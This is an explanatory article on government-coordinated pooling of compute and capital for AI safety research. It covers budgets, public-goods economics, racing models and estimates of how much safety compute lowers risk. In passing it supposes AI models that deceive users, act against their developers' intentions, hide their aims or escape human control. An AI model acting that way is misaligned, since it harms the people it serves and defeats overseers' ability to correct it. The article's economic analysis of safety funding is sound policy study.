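# Government-coordinated pooling of compute and capital for AI safety research

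## What does government pooling for safety research involve, and on what scale?

In government-coordinated pooling, a public body gathers money or computing power from several contributors and makes it available, under common rules, for research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The contributors can be government departments, companies, charities or other states. Safety research means technical work to make AI systems behave as intended, resist misuse and remain open to inspection and correction. The public body either decides what the pooled resources are used for or sets the rules by which others decide.

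Much of the discussion concerns compute, the processing power needed to train, run and study AI models. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, uses the term to cover chips, the software that manages them, and the servers, cabling and cooling around them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI, and adds the skilled people who combine them. Datasets, algorithms and finished models can be copied easily, but a chip is a physical object, so its owner can keep others from using it and can count the hours it runs. Compute is therefore easy to meter and share out, but planners have to ration it because a chip running one job cannot run another.

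### What safety researchers need

Safety researchers first need to be able to run a large model. The model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, must be held in the chips' memory while it runs. BLOOM, an openly available language model from 2022, has 176 billion parameters, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Heim and Anderljung (2022) pointed out in *Future of Compute Review*, a submission to a British government inquiry, that a researcher's single computer cannot run a model of this size. Nvidia's DGX A100, which can, cost more than $199,000 at its release.

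Testing a safety method can take many training runs. To test a technique meant to make a model less likely to deceive its users, a team has to train one copy with the technique and one without, then compare them. Chance affects the outcome of training, so the team repeats each run from different random starting points. A technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so the team also repeats the comparison at several sizes. Testing two variants at three sizes, with five repetitions of each, takes 30 training runs.

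University budgets have not kept up with the cost of such work on frontier models, the most capable of their time. Heim and Anderljung reported that the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled every six months since 2010, while the computing power that a dollar buys had doubled only every two and a half years. At those rates, compute grows 32-fold in two and a half years while its unit price halves, so the cost rises sixteenfold. From 2016 until they wrote in 2022, every system that set a new record for training compute came from a private laboratory.

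Funding for chips does not by itself give researchers access to those companies' models. Developers often keep a model's parameters private and let outsiders send it questions through an interface, which Heim and Anderljung call structured access. This is enough for many tests of how a model answers, but interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, needs the parameters or at least readings of the model's internal activity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks, has access to leading models before their release. It lists this access among its main resources, along with its budget and its more than 100 technical staff.

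Such staff are scarce. Michael Kratsios, the top science official in the White House, told Congress that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. They also need secure premises. A thief who copied a frontier model could run it without the developer's restrictions, and some tests produce dangerous knowledge even when nothing leaks. Heim and Anderljung describe scientists who reversed the aim of a drug-discovery system so that it searched for toxic molecules. It produced several new ones predicted to be more toxic than known chemical warfare agents.

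### Five forms of pooling

Governments can bring these resources together in at least five ways.

| Form | Who owns the equipment | Who pays | Who allocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned cluster | The state, or a university or laboratory acting for it | Taxpayers | The operator or the sponsoring ministry |
| Compute credits | A cloud company or AI developer | The government if it buys them, the company if it donates them | The public body that hands them out |
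| Matched grant fund | The grantees, or the firms they rent from | Government and outside donors, in agreed proportions | The fund's managers or a joint panel |
| Joint research consortium | Each member keeps its own | The members, in cash, staff or machine time | A board of the members |
| Legally required contribution | The companies, or the state after collection | The companies that the law names | A regulator or a body set up by statute |

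The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a cluster, a group of chips wired together to work as one system. In 2025 the government committed to expanding its capacity twentyfold, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. Davies and Vipra sort public compute into four families: general-purpose supercomputers, machines built for AI, networks of smaller centres, and vouchers for commercial services. Machines built for AI are the only family for which they list safety research among the purposes well served. They also warn that these purchases could entrench the dominant suppliers unless the government acts on the market at the same time.

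Credits entitle the holder to a stated value of processing time on someone else's machines. They require no construction and can be used quickly, but Davies and Vipra warn that vouchers may just subsidise incumbent companies. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes up to £200 million in donated credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory, alongside £100 million from the state. These credits are for AI models, which is narrower than general processing time, and the laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats rather than work on making AI safe. If the two companies count the credits at list price, the gift costs them less than its face value.

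In a matched fund, the government promises a set amount for each pound or dollar that others contribute. The Alignment Project, led by AISI, is a similar joint fund, but its public description includes no matching formula. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks from Misaligned AI Systems* lists the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon's cloud business and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences among the project's backers. Members of a consortium do the research together as well as funding it. The most extensive form of this collaboration is the joint "megaproject", which Sastry and colleagues include among the ways to steer compute. All four forms rely on consent or ordinary taxation. Governments could instead legally require contributions, for example through a levy on developers or a duty to set aside a share of their chips.

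A government also has to decide whether to give researchers compute or cash, and Heim and Anderljung gave reasons for each. Cash lets a team buy what it lacks most, which may be an engineer or a dataset. But university purchasing rules can make it hard to buy compute at all, and a national fund could negotiate better prices than a single laboratory. With enough demand and expertise, the state might save more by building its own facility.

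### Coordination and central direction

A planner can coordinate research without directing it, by setting common rules for who may apply, how contributors share costs, which safeguards are required and what researchers must publish. Under central direction, the planner chooses the projects, deciding which questions to study, which teams will study them, and how much money and compute each team gets.

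Heim and Anderljung's main doubt about a central planner was whether it should direct research, since they expected that researchers might allocate funds better than officials. But they also called for a coordinating rule under which projects granted more compute would face stricter review of their risks. Applicants would still choose their own topics under this rule.

Real programmes mix the two. AISI has priority access to AIRR and to the UK's planned exascale machine (one that performs at least a billion billion calculations a second), so the state has decided in advance who gets to use them first. But the outside researchers who apply for AISI's grants bring their own proposals. The distinction affects what the evidence can support. If companies and donors cannot agree on terms among themselves, that is a reason for someone to coordinate them, but it doesn't show that officials can pick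 the better experiment.

### Public budgets beside industry investment

The usual figure for AISI's annual budget is £66 million, which was the allocation for 2025/26. Mint cited it in September 2026 when it described the institute as the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. DSIT, the UK's science and technology ministry, plans to allocate £60 million a year for the following four years, up to 2029/30. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced a further £120 million for the institute without stating the period. Spread evenly over four years, this would raise the annual budget to £90 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate £60 million is about $80 million.

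The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that evaluates advanced models. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts this at about one-eighth of the British budget and reports that the center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times as many staff. That funding ratio is lower than the two budgets imply after currency conversion.

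CAISI's budget may grow. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists its current funding as $11.0 million, slightly above the usual figure, and the administration's request for fiscal 2027 as $28.0 million. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor said at the hearing where Kratsios spoke that the need was closer to $100 million. Neither proposal had become law by 12 November 2026, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill for the department was still a draft (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

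Industry spending is much larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware after the companies' first-quarter results. That is $83 million an hour, so together they would spend the equivalent of AISI's £60 million in just under an hour.

The comparison shows little beyond the size of the industry. The $725 billion is capital spending on data centres, chips and other equipment that will last for years. Much of that equipment serves paying customers. Some of it supports research, including safety research, but the total doesn't show how large either share is. It also omits salaries, which are a large part of any research group's costs. AISI's annual budget, by contrast, leaves out the public machines it can use. AISI values the compute to which it has priority access at more than £1.5 billion,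 or about $2 billion. Comparing capital with capital is fairer, and it puts the public side at roughly 0.3 per cent of the four companies' plans for one year. Even that overstates the public side, since AISI shares the machines with other users and the state is paying for them over several years.

### What $50 million a year buys

A budget becomes easier to judge once it is in chip-hours, each of which is one AI chip working for one hour. Take a programme with $50 million a year for compute, five times CAISI's whole budget, and assume that it rents chips at $2.50 an hour:

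- $50 million ÷ $2.50 = 20 million chip-hours
- 20 million chip-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = about 2,280 chips running without a break

The $2.50 is an assumption, but it can be checked against the cost of owning the chips. Heim and Anderljung quote a price of $199,000 for a DGX A100, which holds eight chips, or about $24,900 a chip. If each chip runs continuously for four years, the hardware costs 71 cents per chip-hour. At that price, $50 million buys 2,010 chips, which provide about 70 million chip-hours over the four years. A programme that spent the same sum every year would have about 8,000 chips running by the fourth year. This estimate is generous because it leaves out electricity, buildings and operators, allows for no idle time, and uses the release price of a chip from 2020. Newer chips do more work per hour but cost more to buy.

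Whether it rents or buys chips, the programme would have far fewer than a frontier developer. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, says its Colossus supercomputer has one million GPUs, the chips most AI runs on. The programme's 2,280 rented chips would equal 0.23 per cent of that number, and its 8,000 purchased chips 0.8 per cent. Colossus could provide the programme's 20 million rented chip-hours in 20 hours. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI $1.25 billion a month for the capacity of one data centre, Colossus 1. At that rate, $50 million would cover about 29 hours.

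Most of a safety programme's work does not need a fleet of that size. Eight chips can hold a model as large as BLOOM, so 2,280 chips could run 285 copies at once, or fewer copies of something larger. That is ample for testing existing models, examining their internals and retraining them on a modest scale. The budget would cover few runs that train large models from scratch. Heim and Anderljung cite an estimate of $9 million to $23 million for the cloud computing behind PaLM, a leading Google model of 2022. At those prices, the whole $50 million would pay for between two and five such runs, while the comparison of a single safety technique could require 30. Researchers who want to know whether a technique still works when models are trained at today's frontier scale would have to borrow a developer's machines.

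## Why would companies and donors leave safety research underfunded?

Frontier developers own the computers that the largest safety experiments need, and they employ their own safety researchers. The economic case for adding public money is that these companies, and the donors who also fund such work, will stop paying while more research would still be worth its cost to society, which economists call a market failure. This case has four premises: rivals can use a published safety method without paying for it; part of the harm from unsafe AI falls on people who neither build nor buy it; developers who race each other give up safety for speed; and some experiments yield nothing below a minimum size.

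### Published methods as a public good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the usual definition of a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be kept from using. If Bob pays for a streetlight, his neighbour Sally gets the light too. Scientific ideas are also public goods unless a patent protects them.

A published safety method is a public good. Suppose a developer spends $10 million finding a training technique that makes models less likely to deceive their users, and publishes it. Its four rivals can adopt the technique without sharing the cost. Chip time is a private good, so a planner who pools compute is buying a private good to produce a public one.

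In 1954, Paul Samuelson set out how much a society should spend on public goods. A buyer of bread stops when another loaf is worth no more to him than its price. Everyone shares the same unit of a public good, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. Hammond notes in *The Economist as Social Physician* that earlier writers had already seen the need to add these values up. Under Samuelson's condition, spending should rise until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost. For safety research, a marginal benefit is what one more dollar of research is worth to a person or company, and the marginal cost is that dollar.

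### The condition in numbers

In a hypothetical industry with five developers, S is the total spent on published safety research, in millions of dollars. Each developer gains 4√S from that research, and everyone outside the industry gains a combined 20√S. The square root represents diminishing returns, since quadrupling the spending only doubles the gain. These figures are illustrative, not estimates.

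A developer acting alone funds research until an extra dollar brings it only a dollar. Its gain from total spending S is 4√S, so an extra dollar brings it 2/√S, which falls to one dollar at S = 4. The other four companies use the same results and have no reason to fund more, so total spending stays at 4 whoever pays. If the five form a consortium and count their combined gains, an extra dollar brings them 10/√S, and they spend 100. If a planner also counts the outsiders' gains, an extra dollar brings 20/√S, and spending rises to 400, where Samuelson's condition holds.

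| Who decides | Gains counted | Spending | Everyone's gains | Gains minus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer alone | 4√S | 4 | 80 | 76 |
| Consortium of five | 20√S | 100 | 400 | 300 |
| Planner for all | 40√S | 400 | 800 | 400 |

The shortfall is 396. The five companies could close 96 of it themselves and would profit from doing so, since their joint gain after costs would rise from 36 to 100, but each would still prefer that the other four paid. Only the remaining 300 requires someone to act on behalf of outsiders. The first 96 does more good than that 300, because it raises the net gain to society from 76 to 300, while the rest raises it to 400. A government that only got the companies to cooperate would secure more than two-thirds of the possible improvement without funding any research itself.

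Taxpayers should not cover the last 300 of spending alone. That spending brings 200 in benefits to outsiders and another 200 to developers, so both groups gain only if each pays between 100 and 200 of it. This is a reason to combine public and company money.

The size of the shortfall depends on how quickly returns diminish. If gains rose with the logarithm of spending instead of its square root, with the same multipliers, the three stopping points would be 4, 20 and 40. The optimum would be ten times what developers would spend alone, compared with a hundred times in the square-root case.

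Donors can narrow the gap to the extent that they care about outsiders. A foundation that valued a quarter of the outsiders' gains as its own would value the research at 5√S and raise total spending to 6.25. The developers could then stop paying, since none of them wants total spending above 4. Auburn University's *public goods* describes this situation, in which the party with the most to gain finds it worthwhile to buy the whole good and ignore the small free riders. Even a foundation that counted all of the outsiders' gains would stop at 100, because it would leave out the research's value to developers.

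### Work that companies keep to themselves

Companies do not have to publish their safety research. A developer can keep a filter for dangerous requests inside its own product. The method is then what economists call a club good, meaning that many could use it at once but the owner decides who does. *Pure and Impure Public Goods* calls the definition of a pure public good highly restrictive, and Samuelson faced the same complaint in 1955. According to Hammond, the economist Stephen Enke objected that highways, libraries and police protection all serve each user less well when they are crowded. Samuelson conceded that many government activities combined features of public and private goods.

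Safety research is also a blend, and the public-good argument applies only to the part that others could use. Secrecy gives each company a reason to pay for research, but it can also lead companies to repeat each other's work. If each of the five developers in the example spent 4 on private research and they all made the same discoveries, the total of 20 would buy only what 4 buys when one company publishes. Secrecy therefore makes the industry's total safety spending a poor guide to how much it has learned. A sensible planner would leave product features to the companies and fund research on condition that the results are published.

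### Harm to outsiders, and who could be made to pay for it

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes the dangers of advanced AI as global externalities, meaning effects on people who are not party to the transaction. It gives the examples of systems that can reinvent dangerous chemicals and malware that threatens critical infrastructure. Someone poisoned by an AI-designed toxin may never have used the system or lived in the country that regulates it. A national government that ignores people abroad will therefore also spend too little on safety research. If half the outsiders in the example live abroad, it counts a benefit of only 30√S and stops spending at 225.

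In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds a similar mismatch in preparation for AI crises. Companies profit from speed and market share, while society benefits from the capacity to absorb shocks. Many people benefit a little from such preparation, but the burden falls on the few who must slow down or maintain spare capacity. The mismatch is probably smaller for safety research, because some of it improves the product.

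The law could make developers pay for part of the harm they cause. Full liability would move the outsiders' 20√S onto the companies' accounts, adding 4√S to each developer's gain from safety. A consortium of the five would then spend 400, as the planner would, without a public research budget. In theory, this makes liability a serious alternative to government funding. But a developer acting alone would count only 8√S and spend 16, because liability does not stop its rivals from using its research for free. Liability also cannot be full in the worst cases. A company cannot pay damages beyond what it owns, so it ignores losses above that level, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

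Even without lawsuits, a developer whose model causes a scandal loses customers, so protecting its reputation is part of its private gain from safety. But customers can punish only the failures they notice and can trace to a company. A bad enough accident might also scare them away from the whole industry. In that case the industry's reputation is a public good for the five developers, and each can leave the others to protect it.

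### Jones's estimate

The 20√S is an invented figure for what outsiders gain, so the real gain still has to be estimated. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that US agencies place on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the annual US gross domestic product (GDP) per head of about $85,000. Jones deliberately counts only the benefit to people already alive.

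In Jones's model, the population decides as one how much consumption to give up in order to lower a single risk of extinction, which strikes at the end of a period of perhaps ten years. People go on paying until the last dollar spent on safety is worth no more to them than a dollar of consumption. This gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, about 180. The remaining term, η, measures how well spending works: it is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1 per cent, the right-hand side comes to 0.018, or about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

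For the full calculation Jones assumes that the risk without any spending is 1 per cent, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. The result is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a long way:

| Assumption changed | Share of GDP per year |
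|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, letting the initial risk vary between zero and 2 per cent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of the runs. It was zero in 33.1 per cent, mostly those in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, optimal spending falls to zero if the risk is 0.1 per cent or if spending is a fifth as effective.

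There is little evidence for either assumption. For the size of the risk, Jones can cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, well above the 1 per cent in the baseline. There is no comparable source for how much risk a dollar removes.

The percentages also look too high for the inputs. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a head and removes a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The discrepancy appears to come from the units of time. The value of life enters the equation in years of consumption, while spending enters as a share of income over the whole ten years. If that is right, the figures from the simulations are also too high, and more of the simulations would give an answer of zero. The short formula would give 0.18 per cent of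 GDP a year instead of 1.8.

Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1 per cent of US GDP at more than $310 billion, so even 0.18 per cent is about $56 billion a year, some 700 times AISI's planned budget. Jones told Gilson that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That may well still be true after the correction, but only if spending works about as well as the short formula assumes; on the baseline assumptions, the corrected number is zero.

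Jones's model has everyone decide together, so it estimates what a planner should spend. It does not include companies, so it cannot show how far their spending would fall short. Jones discusses companies only at the end, calling the externalities of AI laboratories "clearly huge" and asking, but not answering, whether governments should tax the chips and spend the revenue on safety research.

### Racing developers

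*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the competitors as n teams racing to be first to build a powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

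Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that one team considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it expects to gain εse/µ. Against that, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that event it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. Gain and loss balance at

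s = µ / (en)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With µ = 1 and complete enmity, it is 80 per cent for five teams and 50 per cent for two. Halving the enmity reduces it to 60 per cent for five teams and to zero for two. Armstrong and colleagues accordingly favour building trust between teams and merging them into joint projects.

In this model, disaster becomes more likely as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two completely hostile teams and µ = 2, the paper's formulas give a zero chance of disaster when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when each knows both. A team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks. A joint safety programme would therefore have to be careful about what members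 learn of each other's progress, even while sharing safety methods freely.

The model assumes that safety only slows a team down, which is an obvious weakness. Customers dislike assistants that invent figures or delete the wrong files. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, objected to the model on the grounds that a system has to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world. The commenter gave no data, but the point is hard to dispute. Commercial demand gives developers a reason to pay for some safety research, and a public programme that paid for the same work would mostly save them money.

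Demand is weaker for research on failures that customers don't see. A model that misbehaves once in ten million conversations, or only when given an opportunity that ordinary use never provides, sells just as well until there is an incident. Competition also limits how much published research a company can fund from its sales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopping centre that provides free parking and recovers the cost through its prices. A rival can build next door without a car park and undercut it. A developer that pays for everyone's safety research out of its subscriptions can similarly be undercut by a rival that doesn't.

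The model also leaves out safety research, but a small extension can include it. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If it lowers the score by k units instead, the same derivation gives s = µ/(ken), so a method that halves k doubles the level of safety, until it reaches 1. For five hostile teams and µ = 1, safety would rise from 20 to 40 per cent. Published research can therefore help even if the race continues. However, a developer that finds such a method privately has some reason to keep it secret, because the method lets it move faster at the same level of safety.

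### Experiments with a minimum size

An experiment that needs 30 training runs to produce a reliable result doesn't fit the square-root example, which assumed that every dollar helps and that the first dollars help most. Suppose the experiment costs $60 million and is worth $20 million to each of five developers and $100 million to outsiders. No developer would pay for it alone, though the five together would. A donor with $30 million could fund only half of it, which may be worth nothing. Pooling makes possible an experiment that separate budgets cannot buy, provided each contributor trusts the others to pay as well.

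A modest cluster is enough for most safety research, and developers already have machines for the rest. The need for large-scale compute therefore justifies a public programme only when an experiment is large and costs more than its results are worth to any one developer. Probably only a minority of safety research meets both conditions.

Ho and colleagues propose an international AI Safety Project partly to achieve scale, by bringing researchers together and giving them compute and access to advanced models. They worry that the project might not get adequate access to those models, and that it might draw safety researchers away from frontier laboratories, where they could be more useful. If it drew researchers away, public spending would rise by more than the amount of research.

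### From market failure to government

Samuelson did not claim to have shown that governments would do better. "The solution 'exists'; the problem is how to 'find' it," he wrote of the best level of spending. The planner in the example reaches 400 only because the example supplies the 20√S. A real planner has to ask developers how much they benefit. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes Samuelson's warning that people gain by pretending to care less about a public good than they do. Developers would have reason to understate their benefit if their contributions depended on it, and to overstate it if taxpayers paid instead.

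Economists have designed ways around this. Under the Groves-Clarke mechanism, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each participant states what the good is worth to them after paying their share of the cost, and receives or pays a sum equal to the total of everyone else's statements. Participants then do best by answering honestly, but the payments required can be very large. Compulsory taxation is simpler and deals with most free riders, but according to Auburn University's page, politics offers no plausible way to work out the right amount. Hammond concludes that Samuelson's 1954 paper left readers with two methods that do not work, the market and voluntary public finance, and no sense of what a workable alternative might be.

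A planner can also set the right budget but spend it badly. If only a fraction q of its money produces useful research, and it sets its budget knowing this, the net gain to society in the example is 400q. Developers acting separately produce a net gain of 76, so a planner does better even if it wastes four-fifths of its money. A working consortium produces 300, so a planner that wastes more than a quarter of its money does worse than the consortium. The strength of the case for government therefore depends on the assumptions that companies cannot cooperate without it and that officials can choose research reasonably well.

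## How much risk would more safety compute remove?

Jones had to assume how much risk a dollar of safety spending removes. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, tries to estimate how much risk safety compute removes. Gan models one frontier developer during a takeoff period, in which AI systems go from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The developer starts with 45 per cent of its chips serving customers, 50 per cent on capability research (which makes models more powerful) and 5 per cent on safety research. At that split, the takeoff lasts 18 months.

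A regulator can change the split within two limits. The first is a service budget, which caps what customers lose by having less computing time or getting better models later. In the main case, the cap is 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. The second is a deadline. No stage of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the developer. Within these limits, the regulator minimises the chance of catastrophe, which Gan defines as a permanent loss of human control over AI.

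### From compute to risk

The danger in the model has two parts. State risk accrues every month, because a model in use has repeated chances to be misused or to act against its developer's intentions. Step risk comes with each advance in capability, however long the advance takes. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, K, which divides both risks by e^K. Adding up the remaining danger over the takeoff gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of catastrophe is

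P = 1 − e^(−H)

Each month, knowledge grows by

0.086 × (½ + ½ √(s/5))

where s is the percentage of compute that goes to safety research. The first half in the brackets is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a developer finds out by studying its deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute.

At the starting share of 5 per cent, knowledge reaches 1.55 after 18 months and divides the danger at that point by 4.7. Customers can fund a safety share of at most 14.8 per cent at a constant rate within the budget. Knowledge then reaches 2.11 and divides the danger by 8.2. Protection is weaker in the earlier months, so cumulative hazard over the takeoff falls by less, from 1.39 to 0.86, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 per cent.

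The same sacrifice by customers reduces risk more if it comes early, because knowledge gained at the start lowers risk throughout the period that follows, and customers lose less while models are still weak and chips scarce. Gan's best customer-funded plan starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5 per cent halfway through the rise in capability, around month 15. This plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. In both cases it removes about 49 per cent of the cumulative hazard.

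These figures rest on assumptions rather than measurements. The 75 per cent starting risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also judged that a stricter safety regime would lower the risk to 40 per cent. Gan treats that second judgment as the effect of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research, the 0.086 in the formula, to match it. Gan therefore assumes that safety research works well. If research were half as productive and the starting risk were still 75 per cent, a constant safety share of 14.8 per cent would lower the risk only to about 66 per cent by Gan's equations. If it were a tenth as productive, the risk would fall only to 73 per cent.

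The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, when systems still under control might help keep their successors safe. In a test where the danger continues after the takeoff, a constant plan on the same budget leaves a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe.

A public programme would add chips from outside instead of moving a developer's own to safety research. The $50 million programme described earlier could rent 0.23 per cent as many chips as SpaceXAI's Colossus holds. If it supported a developer of that size and grew as fast as the developer did, it would raise the safety share from 5 to about 5.2 per cent. Under Gan's formula, the chance of catastrophe would then fall from 75 to 74.5 per cent. $50 million would be a very low price for that reduction. But the estimate depends on the assumed productivity, and on outside researchers having the same access to the developer's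 models as its own staff. Gan's large reductions come from moving about a tenth of a frontier developer's compute, far more than any public budget for safety research now provides.

### Who should give up the compute

A chip does the same safety work whether it comes from customers or from capability research. Taking chips from customers reduces their service but doesn't delay any capability. Each percentage point of compute taken from capability research, however, delays the end of the takeoff by 0.11 months, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also exposes people to state risk for longer. In the baseline, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so a point taken from capability research removes 25 per cent more hazard than a point taken from customers.

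The delay also harms customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research would have released when the takeoff ended. The harm is large if customers could use all of those chips immediately, and small if the chips suit only research.

| Moving one percentage point of compute into safety research | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
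| Cut in cumulative hazard | 0.033 | 0.041 |
| Service cost if customers can use all the freed chips | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Service cost if they can use none of them | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Hazard cut per unit of service cost | 0.084 | 0.062 or 0.111 |

Services are measured in index units, and the whole budget is 3.61 units. Customers are the better source if they can use more than 63.5 per cent of the developer's compute after the takeoff, and capability research is better if they can use less.

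The threshold rises with the service budget, because each further chip taken from customers hurts them more. With a budget of 34.5 per cent it exceeds 100 per cent, so capability research is the cheaper source whatever customers can use. The lowest risks Gan found, from a starting point of 75 per cent, were:

| Services customers may lose | Customers alone fund safety | Research may also be cut, all freed chips usable | Research may also be cut, none usable |
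|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64 per cent of compute, because losing one chip slows it less when it has many. In Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 per cent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On that evidence, Gan favours slowing capability research. However, the 73 per cent includes free users and internal use, so capability research's share could be below 64 per cent.

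This choice matters most to a government that can direct a developer's own machines. The model assumes that the government can do so, and that an inspector can tell safety research from capability research. Anthropic says it assesses its compute as a whole rather than by individual workload, and its estimate that safety took about 6 per cent of research compute comes from rough labels covering a single week.

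### Can researchers use more compute?

There are no researchers in Gan's formula, so knowledge grows with compute whether or not anyone is available to design the experiments. In practice a programme can run short of people. Its absorptive capacity is the amount of money or compute that the available researchers can put to good use. Economists describe such limits with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common one is

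Q = L^(1−b) × C^b

where Q is research output, L is labour, C is compute and b measures how strongly output responds to compute. Doubling both inputs doubles output. Doubling compute alone multiplies output by 2^b, which adds 23 per cent if b is 0.3 and 62 per cent if b is 0.7. Gan's formula is close to the lower case, since doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 per cent raises learning by 21 per cent.

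Even when b is low, buying compute can raise output more than hiring if a field has little compute. If b is 0.3 and a field spends $90 million on people and $10 million on compute, another $10 million raises output by 23 per cent if spent on compute and by 8 per cent if spent on labour. If the field already spends $70 million on people and $30 million on compute, the same $10 million adds 9 per cent through compute and 10 per cent through labour. A planner therefore needs to know what researchers already have as well as how much compute helps in general. A university group without access to large machines is probably closer to the first case.

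This formula assumes that chips can replace people moderately well. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), which uses the same form for science as a whole, notes that more of the money should perhaps go to scientists if they are harder to replace than it assumes. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other, as the percentage change in the ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Above 1, compute can largely replace people. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra chips sit idle until someone hires more researchers.

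Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from wages, chip prices and headcounts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first version treats all research compute alike and gives an estimate of 2.58. Their second accounts for experiments needing more compute as frontier models get larger, and gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If compute and labour start out equally important, a tenfold increase in compute alone multiplies output by about 4.6 under the first estimate and adds nothing under the second.

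The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and the headcounts mix researchers with other staff. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. The size of the ratio does not affect the elasticity if the ratio stayed constant, but a ratio that shifted over the decade could distort both estimates. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the newer paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

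Both versions concern AI research in general, and no comparable estimate exists for safety research. The range is probably wide there too. Retraining a model under 30 different conditions takes a lot of compute and little extra thought, while working out what would count as evidence that a model is hiding its aims may take months of thought and very little compute.

### Research by AI agents

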